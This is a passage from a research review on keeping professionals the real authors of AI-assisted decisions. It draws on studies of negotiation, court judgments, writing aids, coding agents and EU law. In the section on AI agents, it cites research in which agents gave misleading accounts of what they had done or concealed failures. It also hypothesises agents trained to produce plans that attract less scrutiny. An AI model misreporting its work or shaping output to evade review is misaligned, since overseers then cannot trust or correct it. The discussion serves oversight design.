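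Participants then answered ten written questions without access to the documents or the AI, though they could consult any material they had kept. A language model scored nine of the answers by how many points they covered from a list written by two experienced negotiators.

People with any AI covered 3.65 percentage points more than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 6.05). People using the two versions with the framework covered 2.36 points more than those using plain chat (0.11 to 4.61). Both gains are small. People using the step-by-step version scored 3.19 points higher than those using the completed analysis, but the interval ran from −0.14 to 6.52, so the two versions may not differ. Only about half of the people assigned to each version finished the study, and the share differed between versions, which somewhat weakens all these comparisons.

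Of the three AI versions, participants found the completed analysis the most effortful to prepare with. They rated the effort at 6.55 on average on a seven-point scale, against 6.17 for the step-by-step version. None of the AI versions reduced effort compared with working alone. Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this was because people with the completed analysis had a large amount of AI text to read at the start, on top of the case documents, while the other two groups received information in smaller pieces and could control the pace.

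The participants also knew that a written test was coming. A busy physician can more easily avoid the extra reading by trusting the summary and not opening the original notes. A completed analysis may therefore feel demanding only to people who check it.

The step-by-step version led people to ask for more kinds of analysis. Ma and colleagues counted four kinds: analysing one's own side, analysing the other side, comparing the two, and working out a strategy. They randomly sampled three exchanges from each participant who had at least three. People using the step-by-step version covered 1.68 kinds on average, compared with 0.91 for chat and 0.88 for the completed analysis. Among everyone who used the assistant, those who asked for more kinds of analysis also prepared better, but this may be because more capable people did both.

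Choosing the questions did not make people feel that the result was theirs. They rated their control over the process almost identically in all four versions (5.04 to 5.12 out of 7), but felt less ownership of the work in every AI version than without AI, and least of all in the step-by-step version. Ma and colleagues explain that these participants directed the work while the AI wrote most of its content. A physician who asked the software good questions and then signed its answers could be in the same position.

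Participants who had the framework were no better at identifying the risks of the deal they proposed. Very few people in any version questioned the AI. Only 72 of 2,992 messages (2.4 per cent) asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people overlooked considerations that a decision aid left out. A chest-pain form with no field for what brings the pain on would have the same problem, even if physicians completed it carefully.

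Without AI, more experienced negotiators prepared better, scoring 2.62 points higher for each step on a four-level scale of experience. With AI, experience made no detectable difference. The software may have given novices what the others had learned from experience, or experienced people may have stopped using what they knew. The study does not show which happened. A hospital could check whether senior physicians still make better decisions than new ones when both use the software. If they don't, the interface may be leaving their experience unused.

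### Links back to the source

A professional can check a summary more easily if each statement links to the passage it is based on. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such links that helps people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. The system presents a judgment as a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table showing which evidence the court accepted or rejected. An icon beside each item opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the text, with the surrounding paragraphs still visible.

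Sixteen people each read one 14-page theft judgment in an ordinary PDF reader and another in JudgmentLens, with the order and the cases balanced across the group. After each judgment, they answered five questions, which the first author scored out of ten.

| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.69 minutes | 10.44 minutes |
| Workload (out of 7, lower is easier) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
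| How well they felt they understood (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

Readers were 29 per cent faster, found the work easier and clearly felt they understood more. The study shows no reliable gain in comprehension scores (the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 2.24), though with 16 people it could easily have missed one. This gap between felt and measured understanding would be a concern in a tool for judges, who might feel ready to decide before they are.

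The experiment also could not show whether the links help people catch mistakes, because the researchers had checked the facts and linked passages against the judgments before the study. A test with deliberately inserted errors could show this.

Links expose distortions better than they expose omissions. If the chest-pain summary had linked "pain at rest" to the triage nurse's entry, the physician might have clicked on it and seen the next line, about the walk to the toilet. If the summary had left out that entry, no link would have led her to it. She also has to know what a link proves. JudgmentLens uses the label "AI Confidence" for how well the source supports an answer, but readers could easily take it to mean the probability that the answer is correct.

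Participants then read a third judgment with the PDF and DeepSeek, a general chatbot. Chen and colleagues do not compare its scores with the others because this condition always came last and used a different case. In interviews, some readers said they could not ask the chatbot useful questions because they did not yet know which points mattered. Participants later rated the plain PDF easiest for verifying information, at 5.50 out of 7, ahead of JudgmentLens at 4.63 and the chatbot at 3.63, but 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently. A professional probably needs both quick links and the complete record.

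### Separate jobs and warning signals

All of these designs leave the professional working on the same task as the AI. Buijsman and colleagues think this often causes problems, because her main job becomes correcting a system whose failures are rare and hard to see. Her attention drifts, and she gets less practice. They recommend defining roles so that people and AI do separate work that together produces a better result.

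Drivers who trust a self-driving system more take longer to react. Researchers found no such delay with systems that only nudge the steering wheel and change the pressure in the accelerator pedal, since drivers still have to drive. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and others, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. A woman went for further tests if either reader flagged a possible cancer. This saved work and detected more cancers, and the radiologist used her skills as before because she never saw the AI's opinion.

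An emergency department could copy the second arrangement by keeping a patient for another blood test whenever the physician was worried or the software flagged the patient. The physician would have to examine everyone properly, because she would have no recommendation to rely on. But false alarms from both would fill beds, and the hospital's rule would prevent her from sending home a patient whom the software had flagged. The arrangement therefore suits cases in which one kind of error is much worse than the other and the hospital is willing to defend the rule to patients.

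Separate roles are not always possible. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a language model can help with programming only by working on the same code as the programmer. For shared tasks they propose defeaters, information that gives the user a reason to doubt an output. Some cast doubt on the system's reliability, such as a warning that a patient is unlike those in its training data. Others support a different conclusion. For example, the opioid-risk system NarxCare could highlight prescriptions from a vet, so that a doctor would see that the painkillers were for a dog.

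In the case of the man with chest pain, the most useful defeater would have been a simple message: "Two nursing entries from tonight are not included in this summary." The software could display this message without interpreting the entries. Buijsman and colleagues expect such signals to help people switch from routine trust to careful checking, but acknowledge that empirical evidence is still lacking.

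They also recommend reflective practice, in which professionals regularly do the task without AI to maintain their skills, as pilots do. It is an open question whether such training helps them notice a system's hidden failures. To guard against unnoticed changes in values, they suggest "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that prompt people to reflect. The physician whose acceptable risk drifted from 1 to 2 per cent might see two of her own cases side by side, both with a risk of 1.5 per cent, one admitted two years ago and the other discharged last week. She would then have to say which decision she stands by. This would take a few minutes every few months, far less time than an interruption for every patient.

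Buijsman and colleagues add that software could adapt to each user's values so that users do not have to adapt to it. That could backfire here, because a system that had learned the physician's current threshold would treat 2 per cent as her considered preference and help to entrench the drift.

### Editing a draft or supplying the reasons

A physician using AI to write a discharge note can edit a full draft, or she can first state her findings, conclusion and reasons and have the software turn them into prose. The finished notes might be identical, but only the second method requires her to reach a conclusion before she sees a draft.

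When she edits, the sentence "I considered cardiac causes and judged the risk to be low" is already on the screen, and she has to notice that it is untrue. If she supplies the reasons instead, that sentence should appear only if she has said something like it. The software could still add a reason she never gave, so it would need to mark any statement that did not come from her.

Some research supports having people contribute before the AI writes. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Candelon and others in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves. Ma and colleagues cite research in which people felt less ownership, less confidence in their abilities and less meaning when they used AI text passively than when they wrote a draft first and asked AI to refine it. Zhang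 and colleagues describe another experiment in which people felt more ownership of AI text when they had to write longer prompts. None of these studies involved clinical notes or court judgments.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method between the two, in which people write the text themselves and ask for one sentence at a time. They can accept the suggestion or ignore it and keep typing. All 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", whom the software presented as a writing coach. For half the participants, the software also imitated the style of a sample of their earlier writing.

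| Measure (seven-point scales unless stated) | Proposal with ordinary AI, compared with the email | Cover letter with "Emma", compared with the email | Effect of imitating the writer's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental workload | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Quality of the text | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Share of the text from AI | 31% | 28% | +5 points |

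AI made writing easier but weakened people's sense that the text was theirs. The difference in cover letter quality and the effects of style imitation on workload and quality were too small to distinguish from chance. Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so the measured effects of the AI may partly reflect the difference between writing an email and writing a proposal or cover letter. The comparison between people with and without style imitation does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned style imitation at random.

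Zhang and colleagues derive five design patterns from this work:

- offer help only when the writer asks for it
- keep suggestions short
- match the writer's own style
- present the AI as a coach who keeps the audience in mind, not as an author
- make AI text look different until the writer accepts it

The experiment provides direct evidence only for matching the writer's style. Every AI task used short suggestions, shown in grey when the writer requested them, so nobody can tell from the results whether those features helped. The coach did not prevent the loss of ownership.

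Style matching also calls for the most caution in high-stakes work, because it led people to accept more AI text while feeling more strongly that the text was their own. That may be harmless in a cover letter, but when a sentence in a discharge note sounds like the physician, she is less likely to notice that she never thought it, and her colleagues are more likely to believe that she did. A hospital would do better to keep AI sentences visibly different until the physician has confirmed the claim in each one. It should also record where the sentences came from. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for future tools because their own editor does not show the origin of a suggestion once a writer has accepted it.

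Software can also help people work out what they want to say. *From Intention to Text* (Fan, Davis and Viberg, 2026) tests WriteFlow, a prototype that discusses a writer's plans aloud, turns them into goals and later checks whether the text meets them. Twelve writers used it in sessions of two hours or more, while a hidden person operated it and GPT-4o generated the replies. Several said that talking through vague ideas made the ideas clearer, and that the checks showed them what was missing. Some writers liked working this way, but the study does not show that WriteFlow improves their writing, because it had no comparison group and did not evaluate the finished texts.

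Supplying the reasons first has a drawback for the note's reader as well as its author, because a tired physician may leave out something that a full draft would have included. To reduce this risk, the software could check the record after she has given her reasons and list relevant facts she did not mention. She would already have made her own judgement, and the nurse's entry about walking would give her a reason to recheck it. This proposal still needs testing against ordinary editing, with errors planted in both conditions.

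### Will professionals stop noticing the friction?

Critics of friction say that experts resent being slowed down by questions they have already considered, and that after a few weeks they answer those questions without reading them. For example, experts would soon answer "Have you reviewed the original notes?" as automatically as they click "accept".

The experiments described above cannot refute this. Those by Ma and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each took place in a single session, and none tested experts at their own work. Zhang and colleagues say that with repeated use, writers might get used to AI help or become more sensitive to losing their own voice.

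In two studies of students, the effects of a helpful structure did not fully last after it was removed. Ma and colleagues describe a study in a graduate robotics course, where a structured way of prompting ChatGPT encouraged behaviour associated with learning. The behaviour did not improve performance, and it stopped when students went back to an unrestricted interface. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which AI prompts helped students give specific and relevant feedback on each other's work, but the feedback became shorter and more generic when the prompts were removed. These results suggest that an interface may have to keep providing the structure, because people do not necessarily turn it into a habit. They do not show whether the effect also fades while the structure is still in place, as the critics predict.

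Some of the complaint is about bad targeting. Suppose the software is wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients. If it interrupts the physician for every patient, only 8 per cent of the interruptions are justified, and she will reasonably learn to ignore them. Suppose instead that it interrupts only when it detects an unusual patient or an omitted note, and that this happens for 60 of the 80 errors and 92 of the 920 correct recommendations. She then sees 152 warnings instead of 1,000, and 39 per cent of them are justified. But the other 20 errors come with no warning, and she may trust those outputs more than she did before.

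The form of the question also matters. A physician can tick a box by reflex, but she has to know something about this patient to answer "What brings the pain on?" A physician who has taken a proper history can answer in three words, while one who has not will have to go and ask the patient. Such a question may also cause less resentment than a prompt that seems to grade her reasoning, since the interviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues accepted AI as support but not as an assessor.

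A hospital should rewrite or remove an interrupting question if physicians' answers have become identical from one patient to the next, or if the question has not changed a decision or uncovered a missing fact in several months. It should first check whether physicians had time to answer and were free to disagree, because no interface can compensate for a shift with eleven patients waiting or a penalty for overruling the software.

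## What must the workplace provide for authorship to be real?

Suppose the hospital gives its physicians a much better interface. The physician enters her own view before she sees a recommendation, every line of the summary links to the original notes, and a warning appears when the summary leaves out a nursing entry. But she still has eleven other patients, and a bed manager still asks her to justify her decision whenever she keeps a patient the software recommends discharging, and never when she agrees with it. Under that workload and pressure, she will soon learn to type "low risk" in the box and move on.

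A good interface gives a professional the chance to form a judgement, but her employer controls whether she has time to form it, what consequences she faces for acting on it, and who must defend the result.

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers about AI systems they had used for at least three months. Six were physicians, five worked in banks, and the other five included crew members at a chain and a recruiting director. The AI had a different role in each group.

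| Role of the AI | Setting | Who decides | Who must explain | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician | The clinician | Ways to check the output that suit their level of expertise |
| Arbiter | Finance | The AI system | The bank worker, to the customer | Reasons and next steps to pass on, and a way to add missing facts |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and resource allocation | In practice the AI system, because its output is the default | Anyone who departs from the output | Ways to examine and challenge patterns, and people to discuss them with |

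The physicians kept the final decision and wanted help checking the AI. One radiologist wanted a warning when the thickness or angle of the scan's slices made the AI less reliable. He also said that experts and trainees need different information. Experts wanted brief signals and trainees needed fuller reasoning, but the systems gave everyone the same output.

The bank workers had to explain loan decisions that software had made. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer saw two friends in very similar situations receive opposite decisions and could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the managers had few ways to record these causes or change the outcome. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry.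 It puts workers in a moral crumple zone every day, even when nothing has gone badly wrong.

The recruiting director's case is the most relevant to the hospital, because his software only made recommendations. His team usually followed them, and he said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Software that officially only advises can therefore end up directing decisions when colleagues expect people to defend disagreeing with it. The bed manager's questions have the same effect with the chest-pain software, even though its designers labelled its output as advice.

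Workers managed by AI also needed more than explanations of single outputs. One crew member wondered why a colleague was always assigned to the bar, a question nobody could answer without examining months of assignments. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, whom he could once have asked.

The study cannot show that the AI's role caused these different needs. Each role appeared mainly in one field, so some of the differences may be due to the field, medicine or banking. The researchers also did not interview customers, patients or the people who chose the systems.

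### When deferring to worse advice is rational

A physician may accept bad advice because she trusts the software too much. But she may also know that she is more accurate and still decide that working out the case is not worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a simple model. A person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case herself, and she chooses whichever has the higher expected value for her. In slightly simplified notation:

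- *A* is the probability that the AI is right.
- *H* is the probability that she would be right if she solved the case herself.
- *G* is what she gains from a right decision.
- *L* is what she loses from a wrong one.
- *E* is the cost to her of the time and mental effort of solving the case.

Accepting the advice is worth *A* × *G* − (1 − *A*) × *L*. Solving the case is worth *H* × *G* − (1 − *H*) × *L* − *E*. She therefore accepts the advice when

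*A* ≥ *H* − *E* / (*G* + *L*)

If no effort were involved, she would accept the advice only when the AI was at least as accurate as she was. Any effort lowers the accuracy she requires.

Suppose the physician would be right for 90 per cent of patients if she worked out each case herself, and the software is right for 86 per cent. She gains 10 points for a right decision, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for the effort of examining the patient properly. Accepting the advice gives her an average of 8.6 − 1.4 = 7.2 points, and working out the case gives her 9 − 1 − 1 = 7, so she defers. The threshold for deferring is an accuracy of 0.90 − 1/20 = 0.85, and the software is just above it. Over 100 patients, deferring leads to four more wrong decisions than working out the cases herself, even though she knows exactly how accurate she and the software are.

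Her employer could change the threshold in this formula by changing the effort required. If better access to the notes halved the effort, the threshold would rise to 0.875 and she would examine the patient. If a crowded department doubled it, the threshold would fall to 0.80, and she would accept software that was right ten percentage points less often than she was.

The model leaves out the penalty for disagreeing with the software, but it is easy to add. Suppose her own answer would differ from the software's for one patient in five, and she loses 5 points for each disagreement because of awkward conversations with the bed manager. Thinking for herself then loses her an average of 1 more point per patient, which has the same effect as doubling the effort.

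The gains and losses in the model are the physician's, not the patient's, though a conscientious physician will count harm to the patient as a serious loss of her own. If a wrong decision lost her 40 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.88 and she would do the work. In the model, she must also either accept the advice or start again, but in practice she could check the one fact most likely to change the answer.

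### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, *B*, for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. The condition for accepting advice becomes

*A* ≥ *H* + (*B* × *H* − *E*) / (*G* + *L*)

A bonus of *E* / *H* offsets the effort. For the physician in the example, it would be 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 points.

The researchers tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. Each image appeared with an AI's answer and its confidence, and participants could accept that answer or choose their own from 16 categories. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three payment schemes with the same maximum payout.

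| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for each right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself and being right | None | 3p on every image | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
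| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, by a margin too large to be chance. Their effects on accuracy are less certain. The paper reports them as statistically significant, but the overall changes are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people are normally too small to establish an effect of that size.

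The fixed bonus also encouraged people to pass off the AI's answer as their own. Some of those who chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer may have agreed with it, but several wrote that they had done so to collect the bonus. A hospital that rewarded physicians simply for entering their own view would probably get the software's answer instead. It would at least have to record each physician's view before showing the advice, which this experiment did not do.

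Bonuses are a poor fit for salaried physicians, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge about fixed-salary jobs in general. A bonus for overruling software would also give patients a new reason to distrust their doctor. The hospital would do better to reduce the effort and penalties that make deferring to the software attractive.

### Time, dissent and evidence

A physician who sees 30 patients in a ten-hour shift has 20 minutes for each. If checking the software properly adds three minutes per patient, she can see only 26. The hospital must then accept the lower number or hire more staff, and it cannot fill all the time the software saves with extra patients.

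The evidence that more time would produce better judgement is indirect. When Feng and colleagues interviewed software engineers, several juniors said they would not have used AI on a test task if they had been given much more time. Holstein and colleagues gave everyone the same five minutes, so their experiment does not show what extra time would do. But it suggests that independent thought reduces output, since people with the targeted bonus reported more mental load and completed about 7 per cent fewer images than those on ordinary pay.

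The right to disagree without penalty has more direct support, though only from interviews. The workers whose AI acted as a manager could follow it without comment but had to justify departing from it. Doctors face a much harsher form of this pressure when an opioid-risk system labels them as overprescribers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody who benefits from approving an AI's output should review it. The paper argues for these measures but does not test them.

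A hospital can still ask physicians for a specific reason when they overrule the software, but it is unfair to ask only then. If the hospital also asked for reasons in a random sample of cases where physicians agreed with the software, they could no longer count on avoiding questions by accepting its recommendation.

Some disagreement does create problems for colleagues. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when some workers ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else." An employer can reasonably expect people to follow a shared rota now and challenge it later, as long as someone with the power to change it will listen. But a patient with chest pain cannot wait, so the physician needs the power to keep him in hospital while the argument continues.

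The physician also needs access to the evidence behind a recommendation and a way to correct it. The bank workers had neither, and their customers suffered as a result. She should be able to open the nurse's entry in seconds, add that the pain returned on walking, and have the risk estimate recalculated with that information. Lee and colleagues show that workers want such access and that lacking it affects their conversations, but they did not measure whether access improves decisions.

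### Practice, training and a say in automation

Like Buijsman and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, because professionals need the skills they practise to judge its output. They also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted work and giving them breaks before their attention fails. The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason for hospitals to take the risk of deskilling seriously, but nobody has established how much practice would prevent it. If the software makes fewer mistakes than physicians working alone, practising without it on real patients would put those patients at risk. A department could use simulated cases instead, or have physicians assess real patients unaided and then show them the software's output before anyone acts.

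Trainees have a harder problem because they must acquire a skill before they can maintain it. One physician told Lee and colleagues that the tools were too opaque to learn from during her training, so she learned to use them only after she had developed her own judgement. That order is a sensible model for training, but one doctor's recollection is weak evidence that it works best.

Professionals also need a say in which tasks their employer automates, and most currently have little. Of the 20 engineers whom Feng and colleagues studied, 16 said their companies encouraged them to use AI. Some had to use a particular tool regularly, and others could use only approved tools. These policies decided much of how work was divided between engineers and AI before any engineer expressed a preference.

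Developers may not know what workers want, either. Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 developers, who aimed to make AI polite, strict and imaginative, while the workers preferred it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical. This mismatch is a reason to consult workers, but it does not prove that consulting them leads to better decisions. In the emergency department, the triage nurses would have been especially worth consulting, since they could have told the hospital what information would be missing from a summary that left out their notes.

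### When the AI agent has already done the work

AI agents make all these conditions harder to meet. By the time the physician gets an agent's request to approve a discharge, the agent may already have cancelled a test and released the bed, and she may never have formed a view of what should happen.

The obvious remedy, asking for her approval more often, would probably lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the agent asked 12 times per patient, she would receive 360 requests in a shift with 30 patients. Answering them would take an hour at ten seconds each, or six hours at a minute each.

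*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports a survey of workshop participants conducted for the software company SAP. Ninety-five per cent wanted a human to confirm an agent's critical business decisions, but participants did not want to manage every step. Only 40 per cent required that a human always remain accountable for what the agent does, so many seem to want the power to approve without insisting on the responsibility that should come with it.

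Reviewing everything at the end can also be difficult, because an agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results can be too long and scattered for anyone to follow. A summary would be shorter, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done or concealed failures. They recommend checking such summaries against the raw record of the agent's actions.

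They also propose limiting what an agent may do without permission and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. For the man with chest pain, the agent could book a clinic appointment without asking, because anyone can cancel it. It could not cancel the second blood test until the physician had recorded her own assessment. She would then decide on the test, the prescription and the bed together, before the agent acted on any of them, instead of approving each separately or reversing them later.

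Employers could check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors or watching for approvals that get faster as the work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer might reuse to judge performance. They also hypothesize a feedback loop, though the paper presents no measurements of it. If developers treat quick approvals from tired reviewers as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that attract even less scrutiny.

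Software developers have already handed agents a larger share of their work while keeping the responsibility. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares how four prominent early adopters divided their work in 2025 with 242 usable responses to a survey of developers in August and September 2026. On two tasks that the early adopters had reserved for people, surveyed users of coding agents thought people and agents should share the work about equally. Yet almost all respondents agreed that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The sample was not representative, since 63 per cent of those who gave a country worked in Germany, and four enthusiasts are a narrow baseline for measuring change.

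### Junior and senior engineers

Feng and colleagues looked more closely at how experience affects control over agents. Five senior engineers helped them design a realistic debugging task, which they gave to ten juniors with at most about a year of full-time experience. The juniors had 30 minutes to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar web application that gave no error messages, using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. Five fixed all three, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none.

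One junior fixed two of the bugs in seven minutes. When the interviewer praised that speed, the junior replied that Cursor had done the work. Another compared coding with agents to free-falling. The group's average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 after the task.

In familiar code, juniors and seniors kept control by giving the AI small, well-defined jobs and checking the results. In unfamiliar code, some juniors relied heavily on the agent, while others avoided it or rejected everything it suggested. Seniors said they used AI there to generate ideas, explain the code or do small tasks, but did the design themselves. The groups are not directly comparable because the juniors did a timed task, while the seniors mostly described their usual practice.

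The seniors had learned from years of reading other people's code and making mistakes before AI could do the work. Some thought AI would help juniors learn faster, but one complained that juniors now reported problems to him without suggesting a cause. Juniors often asked AI first because seniors were busy. Agents may make seniors even busier, because they produce so much code that reviewers become exhausted and let errors through.

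### Reviewing the prompts with the code

Feng and colleagues propose prompt-and-code reviews so that juniors remain authors of their own reasoning. Along with the code, a junior would submit a description of the problem and the expected result, the two or three prompts that most shaped the solution, and a short explanation in their own words of why they chose that solution. A senior would review all of it together.

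Five other seniors tried something similar. Each reviewed the code and full prompt histories of two juniors, with about 12 minutes per junior. They could see where a junior had kept prompting without reading the answers, and where the agent had made changes unrelated to the bugs. But the researchers had already shown them all three bugs, help that a reviewer at work would not have. One senior objected to scrutinising prompts at all, comparing it to questioning someone's use of a programming help site. He also pointed out that a prompt history does not show whether the junior read the output before accepting it.

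The researchers did not test whether such reviews improve code or learning. They suggest submitting only a few prompts because reviews already take a lot of time and juniors may be embarrassed to reveal their false starts. A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether the reviews would sustain learning or turn into bureaucracy.

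### What carries over to medicine and law

The pressures on engineers probably exist in hospitals and law firms too. Employers there also choose the tools, seniors are short of time, and juniors are likely to rely on AI most when they know least. But none of the research on prompt-and-code reviews involved doctors or lawyers, and their work differs from software engineering in ways that affect the proposal.

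Engineers can test code and usually restore an earlier version if a change fails, so a senior engineer can sometimes catch a junior's mistake afterwards. A senior doctor has to review a junior's reasoning before the patient is discharged, because a heart attack at home cannot be undone.

The reviewer of a program also has the whole program in front of her. A doctor reviewing prompts sees only what the junior told the AI, and if the junior never asked the patient about walking, nothing in the prompts will reveal the omission. The review would have to include a conversation with the patient, at least for decisions that could go badly wrong. Law is closer to software, because a supervising lawyer can check that each case the junior cites exists and supports the argument, although she cannot check in the same way whether the client's story is complete.

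Prompts in both professions may contain confidential information, so the record would need the same protection as the patient's or client's file. Juniors might also choose prompts that make them look careful, especially if they expect a regulator or an opposing lawyer to read the record.

A version for the emergency department could be very short. The junior doctor would record what she thought before consulting the software, which output changed her mind, and why she now wants to send the man home. The senior could then ask what would have made her keep him. That question takes less than a minute, and a junior who had relied on the summary would struggle to answer it.

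The written reasons have to be the junior's own, which may be hard to guarantee. After the debugging task, Feng and colleagues asked each junior to write an account of what had gone wrong and how to prevent it. The first participant had Cursor draft it, and the researchers then told the others not to use AI for that part.

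## What do laws and professional rules already require?

Lawmakers and professional bodies have begun to regulate parts of professional authorship, such as the power to overrule an AI system and the duty to check its output, though no statute uses the term. Most of these rules depend on a word that nobody has yet defined, such as "effective", "necessary" or "appropriate".

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

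The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in courts, recruitment, public benefits and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

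- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- "disregard, override or reverse" the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The physician who clicked "accept" already had the final say, which is all that the power to override guarantees. The duty concerning automation bias is more relevant to her case, but being aware of the bias does little to prevent it, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. This duty also falls on the provider, which can put a warning on the screen but doesn't control other causes of the bias, such as how many other patients the hospital assigns her.

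Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specify a number of reviewers, a minimum time per case or the share of errors that reviewers must catch.

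The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A physician arguably lacks the authority if a bed manager can secretly cancel their admissions, and arguably lacks the support if they have eleven other patients. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a hospital could reply that staffing is its own decision. Neither article requires the overseer to be the professional who signs the decision.

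The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls this a significant postponement from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, explains that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but the amendment requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines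 on Articles 14 and 26, which could settle what "effectively" and "necessary" mean.

AI agents fit these rules poorly. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of oversight depend on identifiable moments when a person can intervene. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of messages an hour. If she reviewed every message, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would notice some harms too late. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. They argue that this is compatible with Article 14. It would give her real influence over the agent. However, a physician who wrote rules for a discharge agent in this way would still not have considered each patient who arrived afterward.

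The Act also gives rights to the people affected. Deployers must tell them when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists a decision about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can also obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision.

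This right also applies only to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and the courts. Medical software usually counts as high-risk under medical device law instead. The man with chest pain may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, unless the hospital's software counts as an emergency triage system, which Annex III lists.

### When a human decision is more than a formality

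Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent or necessary for a contract, but in those cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

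An organisation can avoid Article 22 by involving a human in the decision, so it has an incentive to pay someone just to click "accept". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The emergency physician had both, but she did not consider the nurse's note.

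Courts have also examined what the human reviewer does. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

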